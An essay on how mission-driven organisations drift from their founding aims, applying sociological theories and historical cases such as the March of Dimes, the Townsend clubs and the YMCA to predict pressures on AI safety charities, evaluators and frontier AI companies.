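# How idea-driven movements drift from their aims, and what that predicts for AI safety

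## What counts as drift, and what AI safety organisations set out to do

Many organisations exist to advance an idea, such as the abolition of slavery or the banning of nuclear weapons. Some of them eventually work for something else, and others split over what the idea requires. Sociologists have studied this pattern since Robert Michels wrote about European socialist parties before the First World War. It now matters for AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, because some of the organisations that set out to make the technology safe are also building and selling it.

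McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, distinguished movements from movement organisations. They defined a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that amounts to a preference for changing some part of society. A movement organisation is a formal group that adopts those preferences as its goals and tries to achieve them. The American civil rights movement included a large share of the population, and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People was one of several organisations that acted for it. Drift is much easier to document in organisations than in movements, because only organisations have budgets, payrolls and charters. McCarthy and Zald also noted that the people who supply an organisation's money, premises or even labour may have no commitment to its values.

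Scholars use the words for internal quarrels loosely. Kretschmer, in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements*, uses "infighting" for disagreement among activists who share a cause, "factionalism" for more serious and organised rivalry, and "schism" for a formal break. A faction is an organised rival group inside a movement or organisation, and a schism happens when a faction leaves to found or join another organisation. Neither is the same as drift, but a schism may result from drift, when members loyal to the old aim leave, or lead to it, when the people who would have objected are gone. Many splits are unrelated to drift. Kretschmer finds that they are common in good times, when there are enough money and recruits to sustain a second group.

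### Drift and justified revision

Drift is a lasting change in an organisation's goals that its founding aim and the evidence do not justify. Its best-known form is goal displacement, in which a means becomes the end. For example, fundraising may become the purpose of a charity's campaigns instead of a way to pay for them, or an official may keep enforcing a rule long after it stopped serving its purpose. From outside, drift can look identical to justified revision, which is a change of method or priority that better serves the founding aim in light of new evidence.

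Management scholars usually write of "mission drift", and some define it by appearances. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines it as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to be, which can turn out to be useful adaptation. This definition suits a study of reputation but is less useful for judging whether an aim has survived, since an organisation with good publicity could abandon its purpose unnoticed while an honest one was criticised for years over a sound decision. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected instead that the new theory blurred drift with deliberate strategy, whereas earlier researchers had thought of drift as slow, unintended and visible mostly in hindsight. If what matters is whether a change was justified, then intention does not settle whether it counts as drift, and a board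 can cause drift with a single vote.

Microfinance, which provides very small loans to poor people, shows how hard it can be to settle whether an organisation has drifted. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, accused several lenders of drift as they turned towards profit. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, the criticism receded once defenders argued that lenders needed public capital to grow large enough to reach the people in need. But criticism can fade because the answer was good or because the critics grew tired, so a better test is who received the loans. Grimes and colleagues cite research that found drift in lenders that raised their loan sizes and so moved towards wealthier clients.

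Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. What was the founding aim?
2. What changed in spending, staffing or rules?
3. What reason did the organisation give?
4. Would that reason persuade someone who held the original aim and had nothing to gain from the change?

Mission statements help to establish the founding aim but are a poor guide to what has changed since. The sociology course notes *SOCI110 Module 2* distinguish official goals, the usually vague outcomes that an organisation states, from operative goals, the ends that its members seek through its actual procedures. The official goals can stay the same for decades while the operative goals change. Budgets, job titles and voting rules show that change sooner than mission statements do.

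The judge imagined in the fourth question must share the original aim, because an opponent would be glad to see it go. The judge must also have nothing to gain from the change, because people whose salaries depend on a change easily find reasons for it, often sincerely. A founder who has left and holds no shares, a donor who gets nothing back, or a written reason that predates the offer of money can stand in for this judge. Even then, it will sometimes be impossible to tell how the judge would decide.

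### An invented case: the evaluator that starts charging

Suppose a charity called Plumbline opens in 2023 to find out whether new AI models are dangerous and publish the results. Foundations pay for its thirty staff. In 2026 it starts charging the companies whose models it tests, and its directors explain that they cannot otherwise afford the people the work requires.

Real organisations face this pressure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR's Elizabeth Barnes explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that this makes hiring harder, because checking the companies' increasingly intricate safety arguments takes staff who might otherwise work at those companies, and METR has to compete with them for talent. Other research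 groups take company money and disclose it. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

Someone who cared only about catching dangerous models could accept Plumbline's reason if certain facts held. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out several of them in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The fee must not depend on the result, the auditor should disclose its financial ties, and no single client should supply a material share of its income. Elsewhere "material" typically means 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, although Brundage and colleagues concede that an evaluator of frontier AI, with so few possible clients, might struggle to stay below either figure. Plumbline would also have to keep the right to publish without a client's consent, use the fees to pay for deeper tests, and go on reporting unwelcome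 results about paying clients as readily as before. If all this held, the fee would be a justified revision, because the new source of money would have improved the work.

In a second version of the case, one company supplies 60 per cent of Plumbline's income, and its contract allows it to hold back a report until after a launch. Testers who used to look for dangerous abilities move to a consulting team that helps clients pass other people's tests. In the annual report, "publish what we find" has become "share insights with partners". The directors give the same reason as before, but the cost of good staff explains only why Plumbline charges a fee, not why a client can delay publication. This is goal displacement, a form of drift, because Plumbline now shapes its testing to protect income that was meant to support the testing. Plumbline could move from the first version to the second in small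 steps, each with a decent excuse, so a verdict on the fee in 2026 cannot be relied on in 2029.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much it matters who chooses and pays the inspector in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors, and 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, sent a second team to recheck a sample of readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80 per cent, and the plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives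 mattered rather than the auditors' character. However, the researchers introduced all the changes together, so it is unclear which of them caused the improvement. It is also far easier to recheck a plant's emissions than a judgement that an AI model is safe.

Plumbline would face the same pressure even if it turned down fees. AI companies submit to outside evaluation voluntarily and control access to their next model, so an evaluator may hold back a finding that could lose it that access, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Paid evaluation may also become the legal norm. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reviews a US bill and a state law. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers, and a Connecticut law creates a pilot with up to five of them. Developers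 would typically select and pay these verifiers. The essay proposes compulsory insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake in each risk assessment.

### The aim of AI safety and the organisations that pursue it

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes a field that tries to keep AI systems aligned with human goals and to stop them from posing an unacceptable threat to humanity, including extinction. The field overlaps with AI ethics, which has focused more on bias, transparency and the distribution of power.

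Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, one of the field's first organisations, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to countering the risks of AGI, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might do enormous harm. Whether this was a revision depends on how broadly one states the founding aim. If the aim was for humanity to enjoy the benefits of AGI, MIRI kept it and changed its method after finding that the method might defeat it, whereas if the aim was simply to have AGI soon, MIRI gave it up. The broader reading seems fairer, and Campos and Schiff give no sign that anyone stood to profit from the change. But an organisation with worse motives can also restate its aim broadly enough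 to cover whatever it now does.

Most of the early ideas came from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford. From about 2015, influence passed to people from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and to the AI companies they had close ties with. The field now consists of five kinds of organisation.

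Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and employ many of the researchers who study how to make them safe. These companies have had two aims from the start. OpenAI, for example, set out to build AGI and to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues call a combined purpose like this "integrated" and warn that it gives observers no clear standard for judging drift. A company that spends more on building and selling models may be neglecting safety, or it may be securing the position from which it hopes to make AI safe.

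Research charities such as MIRI and METR study the risks of AI and test models, both on a small scale. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation probably employs a few hundred people full-time, including those at state institutes. Funders decide which of these charities exist. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. State institutes test models for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

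Campaign groups are the newest kind of AI safety organisation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts PauseAI and Stop AI, which protest in public, with the "inside game" that safety advocates have mostly played from jobs in companies, government and think tanks. Some people in the field fear that this inside work is "safetywashing", which makes the companies look respectable while they keep developing AI at full speed.

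These organisations all worry about the risks of AI, but they disagree about nearly everything that follows from that, including whether anyone should build frontier models. Each should therefore be judged against its own founding aim. A company that said from the outset that it would build AGI does not drift by building it, even if PauseAI thinks the plan was wrong.

### Why success is hard to measure

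AI safety succeeds when a disaster does not happen, which, as Campos and Schiff observe, gives its organisations almost nothing to learn from. An environmental group, by comparison, can count species or test the water in a river. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and if it never happens, no one can show which project prevented it or whether there was anything to prevent. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, which they choose according to their prior views about which paths are dangerous.

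Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI hold that the money helped OpenAI to succeed and so hastened the risks that the foundation wanted to reduce. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the field, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done good or harm.

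This is dangerous for an organisation under temptation. Staff numbers, publications and access to ministers are easy to count and can replace the aim without anyone noticing. The organisation can also give a respectable defence of almost any change, because no result will ever refute the claim that a safety-minded company must stay at the frontier, or the claim that it must not. The founding aim is therefore little help in judging whether a change is drift. A judge has to rely more on what changed in money, staff and rules, and on whether the stated reason had any consequence that outsiders could check. Narrower aims are easier to check. METR's mission, for example, is to discover and publish evidence about AI systems and their risks, and anyone can see whether it publishes.

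### The evidence and its weak points

Theories of drift explain how it happens, but they draw on a narrow range of evidence. McCarthy and Zald acknowledged that theirs relied heavily on American cases and on organisations of the left. Histories of particular movements add the order of events and people's motives, but they overrepresent movements that broke apart, because those attract writers. Kretschmer makes the related point that conflict looks fatal partly because the quarrels an organisation manages to contain stay out of sight.

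Statistical comparisons of many groups can include the ones in which nothing went wrong, but they are better for studying schism, which has a date, than drift, which is a matter of judgement. The charters, policies and accounts of AI companies and safety organisations are the most directly relevant evidence, but the people who wrote them had the most at stake, and they cover too few years to show which changes will last. Studies of ownership and legal form have trouble isolating the effect of legal constraints, because founders who bind themselves tightly may be the ones who would have kept to their aim anyway. Experiments like the one in Gujarat avoid that problem by assigning the safeguard at random, but there are very few of them, and they come from trades in which a second inspector can check the first one's answer.

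## Theories of why organisations leave their aims

### Leaders who need the organisation

Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), then the largest and richest socialist party in the world. He came to believe that its leaders preached equality while building an organisation that ordinary members could not control. His book *Political Parties* (1911) attributes this more to practical necessity than to bad character.

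*Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Michels's book, begins with the weakness of workers who act alone. They have to organise, but thousands of people cannot meet to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates. At first these delegates have little authority. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a representative could not negotiate over wages without written permission signed by every member. As the work becomes more complicated, it requires people who understand law and accounts and can speak in public. From 1906 the SPD trained such officials at a school in Berlin. Trained officials are hard to replace, so they can ignore the members, and if anyone challenges them, they offer to resign. When a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to leave, and the association expelled the critic.

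After the distribution of power changes, the aim changes too, because the officials now live off the organisation. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, explain that leaders whose income depends on the organisation's survival avoid anything that might provoke the state into suppressing it, which rules out much of what a revolutionary party might do. Michels also noticed that even the SPD's radicals accepted the hierarchy, because they saw the organisation as the only means to socialism and therefore as revolutionary in itself. People who believe this can put protecting the organisation ahead of almost everything else without feeling that they have betrayed the cause. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the SPD became an end in itself for the party elite.

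Michels proposed an iron law of oligarchy: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Most of his evidence came from socialist parties and trade unions, and later researchers found exceptions, including an American printers' union. *Democracy, Organization, Michels* (May, 1965) even argues that Michels's book presents organisation and democracy as compatible.

A more serious objection is that oligarchy and changed aims are separate matters. An oligarchy is an entrenched minority that holds power without a legitimate claim to it. Such a minority may stay loyal to the founding aim, as the Bolshevik leaders did to revolution, and a democratic membership may vote to abandon it. If growing conservatism is part of the definition of oligarchy, the theory cannot explain a radical organisation with a ruling clique. The objection matters for AI safety because most of its charities never had voting members.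 A self-appointed board has run them from the start, so the rise of an elite cannot explain any later change in their aims. The only part of the theory that still applies to them is the claim that leaders acquire a personal stake in the organisation's survival.

Tolbert and Hiatt extend the theory to companies, with scattered shareholders in place of the party's members and managers in place of its officials. The usual remedy is to pay managers in shares, and by 2007 salary made up slightly less than a tenth of the average chief executive's pay at larger American companies. Tolbert and Hiatt find mixed evidence that this works. Even where it works, it rewards managers for raising the share price. In a company founded to make AI safe, shares would give the staff a reason to want growth whether or not it served safety.

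### Rules that become ends

Robert Merton's essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes a form of goal displacement that can happen without a self-serving leader. A large organisation must be able to rely on its officials, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and rewards them for it with promotion and a pension. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake. They then apply a rule even to cases nobody foresaw when it was written, and so defeat its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US authorities refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on an American expedition, had broken his five years of continuous residence.

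Merton illustrated his argument with examples but did not measure how often goal displacement happens. There is also a good case for following rules strictly, especially in safety work, because a rule that staff may set aside whenever it seems pointless will not restrain them when they are in a hurry. An evaluator who insists on an inconvenient test is therefore showing goal displacement only if the test has stopped revealing anything about danger and the evaluator no longer cares.

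### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick looked for the cause of drift outside the organisation. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency had powerful opponents and needed local support, so it handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers.

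Selznick called this co-optation and distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role but no real power, as the TVA did with the farmers' associations that helped to run its fertiliser trials. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to people who could otherwise harm it, usually without saying so. The colleges gained this second kind of influence. The TVA then sided with them against federal agencies that worked on soil conservation and helped poor tenants, left black colleges out of its programme, and gave up a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

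A defender could say that the bargain saved the electricity programme, the larger part of the TVA's work. That might have satisfied someone who cared mainly about cheap power, but not someone who cared about poor farmers. The agency's leaders did not present the bargain as a trade. According to Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance*, David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first directors, made its self-serving compromises sound like visionary ideals. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, offers a rival to Selznick's explanation, putting more weight on conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, the TVA's concessions may show who won a fight more than what an agency will give up for support.

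### When organisations become more radical

By the early 1960s many sociologists expected every movement organisation to grow bureaucratic and cautious. Mayer Zald questioned this in a 1963 seminar, then wrote a paper on it with one of his students, Roberta Ash (later Roberta Garner). Garner and Zald (2012) recalled in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that the class had discussed how an organisation might vanish, decline, grow, split, merge with another, or become more radical or more democratic. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald judged in *Social Movements* that the resulting paper, *Social Movement Organizations* (1966), undermined the belief that oligarchy was inevitable.

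Zald and Ash proposed that an organisation's goals and tactics change with the mood of the people who sympathise with its movement. Organisations grow when the public is interested and friendly, and have to adapt or shrink when interest fades. This pressure is weakest on organisations that demand a lot of their members and try to change individuals instead of society.

Zald and Ash expected organisations to close after succeeding if their goal was narrow or another body had set them up. They expected those with broad goals and their own loyal supporters to adopt new aims. Michels's pattern appears mainly in what they called a becalmed movement, which has neither won nor lost. It keeps enough support to survive, but nobody expects victory soon, so members lose interest and leaders concentrate on keeping the organisation going. AI safety could easily become becalmed, because it can rarely show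 that it has won.

Competition for supporters can make an organisation more moderate or more radical. Groups that seek the same supporters move towards what those supporters want, and if the supporters are growing angrier, a moderate group must harden its demands or lose their support. *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1980) found surprisingly little systematic analysis of relations between movement organisations, so this proposition had less evidence behind it at the time than its plausibility suggests.

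Contrary to Michels, Zald and Ash proposed that if leaders are more radical than members, the members' apathy frees the leaders to pursue more radical goals. In 1977, J. Craig Jenkins reported such a case at the National Council of Churches, an American federation of Protestant and Orthodox churches, where professional staff with little supervision took up causes well to the left of most churchgoers. Zald and Ash also expected that when administrators replace a charismatic founder, the organisation's core would become more conservative and radical splinter groups would leave.

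Fieldwork on two American campaigns against pornography generally supported nine of the propositions, although the exceptions depended on the kind of leaders and on how specific the goals were. Scholars still disagree more broadly about the effects of professional staff. Tolbert and Hiatt cite some studies in which professionals moderated a movement and others in which they sustained one that would otherwise have collapsed. They complain that scholars have mostly asked whether professional leadership is good or bad for a movement's goals in general, which reveals little about when it helps and when it harms.

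### Suppliers who gain a say

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs things it cannot produce itself, and whoever supplies them gains a say in what the organisation does. The supplier has more power the more important the resource is, the freer the supplier is to withhold it, and the harder it is to find elsewhere. The supplier may never have to make a demand, since managers can usually guess what would displease it. An organisation can protect itself by finding other suppliers or building up reserves. It can also invite the supplier onto its board, which is co-optation in Selznick's sense.

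In AI safety, the resources that organisations depend on include money, computing power, skilled researchers and access to unreleased models. The theory also allows dependence to protect an organisation's aims. If a frontier AI company needs scarce researchers who care about safety and could easily work elsewhere, those researchers are suppliers too, and their power may hold the company to its founding aim. Funders choose recipients who already agree with them, so agreement between a charity and its funder does not prove influence, and studies of grants have to separate influence from selection.

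### Exceptions that become the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. An organisation departs slightly from its safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes the new standard from which it makes the next one. The people involved sincerely believe that they are acting safely. In September 2026, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, applied the idea to AI companies. They name four mechanisms:

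- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to wait have to prove the danger.
- **False assurance** treats the absence of disaster so far as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** turns a regulator into a partner of the companies it regulates.

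They find all four in three disasters and then in AI development. The *Challenger* disaster is the strongest evidence for them. NASA's engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

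Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, fits Vaughan's theory less well. Barkett and colleagues stress that operators had grown used to informal workarounds. But the operators made their gravest error, cutting back the emergency cooling water, largely because they had been trained not to let the system overfill. That is closer to Merton's theory. The accident does support the point about secrecy, because a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

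The third case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing had gradually given this software more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator. The case is strong evidence about weak oversight but poor evidence for sincere error, which needs a different remedy from deliberate concealment. Boeing admitted to prosecutors in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software, and Barkett and colleagues themselves write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode them.

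All three cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often the same pressures do no harm, as the paper acknowledges. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all five industries it covered, including aviation. Yet flying has become far safer over the decades, so something must regularly interrupt these dynamics. Accident investigators who are independent of the regulator and confidential reporting of near misses may do this, and the paper recommends both for AI.

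The comparison with AI is also difficult because NASA and Boeing had established standards to depart from, whereas AI companies are still inventing theirs. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse, since whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. They may be right, but the lack of established standards also makes deviance harder to identify. They call the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI, yet they also describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight cannot have eroded if it never existed. The analogy is most useful where a company has published a limit, because outsiders can then see whether the company moves it.

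Even then, loosening a limit may be justified, since the first limits were partly guesses. That depends on the evidence for the change. A test designed to expose the danger could have shown that the old limit was still needed, so passing it is much stronger evidence than a year without an accident, particularly if the new model can do things that the old one could not.

### Predictions for AI safety

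Each theory yields a prediction that documents and events could contradict.

| Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' stake in survival | AI safety organisations with large permanent staffs will not close, or end a main programme, because they judge the work useless or harmful. | Several do so while they still have money. |
| Rules as ends | Companies and evaluators will keep running safety tests that no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. | They regularly retire such tests and explain why. |
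| Co-optation | Safety organisations that give AI companies' staff seats on their boards will drop positions those companies oppose, while their mission statements stay the same. | Their positions change no more than those of similar organisations without such members. |
| Public mood and competition | Campaign groups will harden their demands when public alarm rises and soften them when it falls, even if the evidence of danger has not changed. | Their demands stay fixed, or follow the evidence instead of the mood. |
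| Dependence on suppliers | A safety organisation that relies on one supplier for most of its money or model access will move towards that supplier's priorities, and back again once it finds others. | Its priorities do not move, or do not move back. |
| Exceptions as standards | After several releases without a disaster, companies will loosen their own published safety limits and cite that record as a reason. | The limits hold or tighten over several generations of models without a disaster or a legal requirement. |

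Lightcone's decision to close a core programme is weak evidence against the first prediction, because the theory is about large organisations and Lightcone is small.

Some of the theories contradict each other. Merton would expect a company to cling to an outdated safety rule, and Vaughan would expect it to relax a rule that still matters. Which happens may depend on what the rule costs the company. A company can keep a cheap test for years out of habit, while a rule that delays a profitable release comes under pressure at once. If so, a safety policy could grow longer because the company keeps outdated tests, and weaker because it relaxes rules that still matter.

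Michels would expect a safety charity to grow more cautious if its long-serving leaders answer to nobody. Zald and Ash would instead expect it to become more radical if those leaders hold stronger views than its supporters. To predict the charity's direction, an observer would therefore need to know what the leaders believed before they were secure in their posts.

The two theories about outsiders differ on what happens when an organisation finds a second patron. Resource dependence theory predicts more freedom, because the organisation can risk offending either one. Selznick's account suggests that if the second patron also receives a seat on the board, the organisation may only have another set of interests to satisfy.

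## Organisations that won, lost or outlived their cause

Much of the evidence for these theories comes from histories of single organisations. McAdam and colleagues place several of these histories in an "institutional" school, whose members typically followed one organisation over time and explained changes in its goals by changes in the world around it. These sociologists mainly wanted to know why goals changed, so their work leaves open whether the changes were justified.

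### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided because of polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. By the 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. It funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine. In April 1955, after a trial with 1.8 million schoolchildren, researchers announced that the vaccine worked.

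The sociologist David Sills studied the March of Dimes in *The Volunteers* (1957). Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes his subject as a devoted corps of volunteers whose success raised the question of what they should do next. In July 1958 the charity's president, Basil O'Connor, said it would work to prevent birth defects.

Accounts differ on why O'Connor moved the March of Dimes beyond polio. The charity's own history stresses that he had prepared the move for five years and tested it with opinion polls, and that birth defects, like polio, disable people early in life. Arizona State University's *The March of Dimes Foundation* puts more weight on the fall in polio donations after the vaccine, which left the chapters short of money. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, the charity at first broadened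 its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered after it narrowed the mission to birth defects.

The charity was founded to defeat polio, but by the 1960s it was spending money on genetics research and treatment centres for birth defects. Whether a disinterested supporter would have accepted this depends partly on how much polio work remained. There was little in the United States, where new cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful. But Eleanor Roosevelt, the founder's widow, wrote in a January 1960 column that the charity had to continue its polio programme because some people neglected their vaccinations and earlier patients would need care for a long time (reproduced in Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project, 1960).

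There is a reasonable case against O'Connor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the elimination of polio in the United States to 1979, two decades after the change, and The Bridgespan Group (2017) reports that the world still had 74 cases in 2015. A supporter who wanted to end polio everywhere could have asked him to take the vaccine abroad. He had also spent five years preparing, so he was looking for another cause by 1953, before anyone knew that the vaccine worked. And opinion polls can't establish where a polio charity can do the most good, because they only measure which causes donors like.

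Still, a prudent leader plans ahead, and a charity that lives on small gifts cannot pursue a cause that nobody will fund. O'Connor also announced the change publicly, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. The charity's experience of paying for medical research carried over to the new field. It funded Robert Guthrie, who developed a blood test for the inherited disorder phenylketonuria in newborns, and it later funded a treatment for breathing difficulties in premature babies. These results came too late to justify the 1958 decision, but they are what one would expect if its reasoning was sound. Anyone who had given money to protect children from paralysis would probably have approved, so this is the strongest of the classic cases for treating a successor goal as a justified revision.

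The later changes at the March of Dimes are harder to defend on the same grounds. The charity took up premature birth in the 1970s. In 2003 it set out to cut the rate of premature birth by at least 15 per cent by 2010, and in 2005 it formally added premature birth to its mission. The rate went on rising, and the charity extended the campaign to 2020. Today it describes its mission as the health of all mothers and babies. That work can never be finished, so its leaders may never again have to ask whether to close.

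### The Townsend clubs as their support fell

In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California doctor, began writing to a local newspaper with a plan to end the Depression. The government would pay every retired American over sixty a pension, which he later put at $200 a month, provided they spent it within thirty days. A sales tax would cover the cost. By 1936 his organisation claimed more than three and a half million members in clubs across the country.

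Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 instead. The encyclopedia entry *Townsend Clubs* attributes the movement's decline to the growing effectiveness of Social Security and to a quarrel over whom to support in the 1936 presidential election. Many older people then found jobs during the Second World War, and Time magazine reported that up to 40 per cent of club members in Long Beach and San Diego had gone back to work. But the Social Security Administration's *Excerpts From Francis Townsend's Autobiography* notes that the movement had weakened only somewhat by 1943, because few people yet received Social Security and the payments were small. Social Security did not overtake old-age welfare until Congress amended the law in 1950.

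Sheldon Messinger published a study of the Townsend organisation in 1955. He observed that the organised part of a movement may remain intact long after the movement has lost its force, and asked how it adapts. The Townsend organisation had turned to selling goods and holding social events, and its leaders by then worked mainly to keep it going. Messinger attributed these changes to the movement's decline.

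That explanation is probably incomplete. The encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan* describes card parties, quilting bees and raffles at the movement's height in 1936, and Townsend licence plates, tyre covers and badges that raised money for the national treasury. According to History News Network, the organisation was led from the start by both the doctor who believed in the plan and businessmen who built the clubs and earned commission. The trade and the parties therefore came before the decline, and may have been what remained as the political campaign shrank.

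Townsend went on advocating his plan, and the organisation's stated aim never changed, but less of its activity served that aim. In 1936 a committed supporter would have bought a raffle ticket to help pay for lobbying. Once the proceeds went mainly towards keeping the clubs open, the raffles had become a case of goal displacement. The same supporter might also have questioned the plan itself. For anyone who chiefly wanted old people to have an income, the 1950 law was a partial victory and a reason to campaign for higher Social Security payments. Revising the plan may have served that goal better than sticking to it. Despite the sales, the organisation disbanded nationally in 1966, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Townsend Plan*.

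### The temperance union after Prohibition

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in the United States in 1874, campaigned for total abstinence from alcohol and a legal ban on its sale. *Membership, Mobilization, and Policy Adoption in the Gilded Age* (Chamberlain and Yanus, 2021) examines the union's campaigns in the states for temperance teaching in schools, a higher age of consent and limits on tobacco sales. The union got its national ban in 1920 and lost it in 1933, and drinking became respectable among the kind of people who had once led the union. It did not start to preach moderation, as an organisation that followed public opinion would have done.

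The union did the opposite. For *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, Gusfield (1955) read its journals and reports, interviewed its current leaders and traced the social position of its local leaders from 1885 to 1950. Before Prohibition, the union presented temperance as a way to solve the problems of the poor. After repeal, it expressed moral indignation at how the upper middle class lived, and its local leaders increasingly came from lower down the social scale. Gusfield concluded that the theory that movements adapt to their surroundings did not fit this case. He argued that the message changed because the union no longer represented the dominant classes.

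His evidence leaves the order of events unclear. Women who saw no harm in a cocktail may have left first, leaving the stricter members to set the tone, or the strict tone may have driven them out. Either way, the union could have become stricter without any member changing her mind.

Abstinence was the union's main plank from the first convention, so it seems fairer to say that abstinence was the founding aim and the union did not drift. If the aim was instead to relieve the suffering of poor families, the union did drift, because it came to treat abstinence as an end rather than a means. But an organisation can keep its aim and still pursue it badly. The failure of Prohibition was evidence against a legal ban, and someone who wanted less drunkenness might have turned to taxes or licensing. It was much weaker evidence against abstinence itself, and the union's leaders could fairly reply that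 the popularity of drinking did not make it harmless.

### The YMCA and the Veterans of Foreign Wars

The Young Men's Christian Association began in London in 1844 as an evangelical society. Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton published a study in 1963 of how the American YMCA moved from evangelism to general services. Between about 1860 and 1900 many local associations argued over how much to emphasise physical training and evangelism, while formal religious programmes declined. Zald and Denton explained the YMCA's flexibility by four features:

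- It depended on people who paid for its services.
- It was a federation of local associations.
- Its paid secretaries had no highly developed ideology and depended on local boards.
- Its stated goal of developing character was broad enough to justify a wide range of programmes.

The YMCA's buildings show how far the need for income could draw it away from its religious aims. *YMCA and the Development of Informal and Youth Work Education* (2024) describes the New York branch on 23rd Street, which had lodgings for 400 members, a gymnasium, a bowling alley and a library of 20,000 volumes. It became the model for most of the thousand or so buildings the YMCA built between the mid-1870s and the First World War. A branch with a bowling alley has to attract enough people to fill it, and the young men who pay to use it may not be interested in religious teaching.

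Someone who cared about saving souls could have accepted the gymnasium as a way to get young men to hear the gospel. That defence works only if the men heard it once they were inside, and the decline of religious programmes suggests that fewer did. In 1957 Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, judged the YMCA by its founders' standard, which treated social work as a by-product of winning souls. The YMCA had drifted by that standard, even though it still described itself after its centenary as a fellowship united by loyalty to Jesus Christ. It may well have done more good with its beds and gymnasiums than it would have as a mission, but someone who held the original aim would not have accepted that as a defence.

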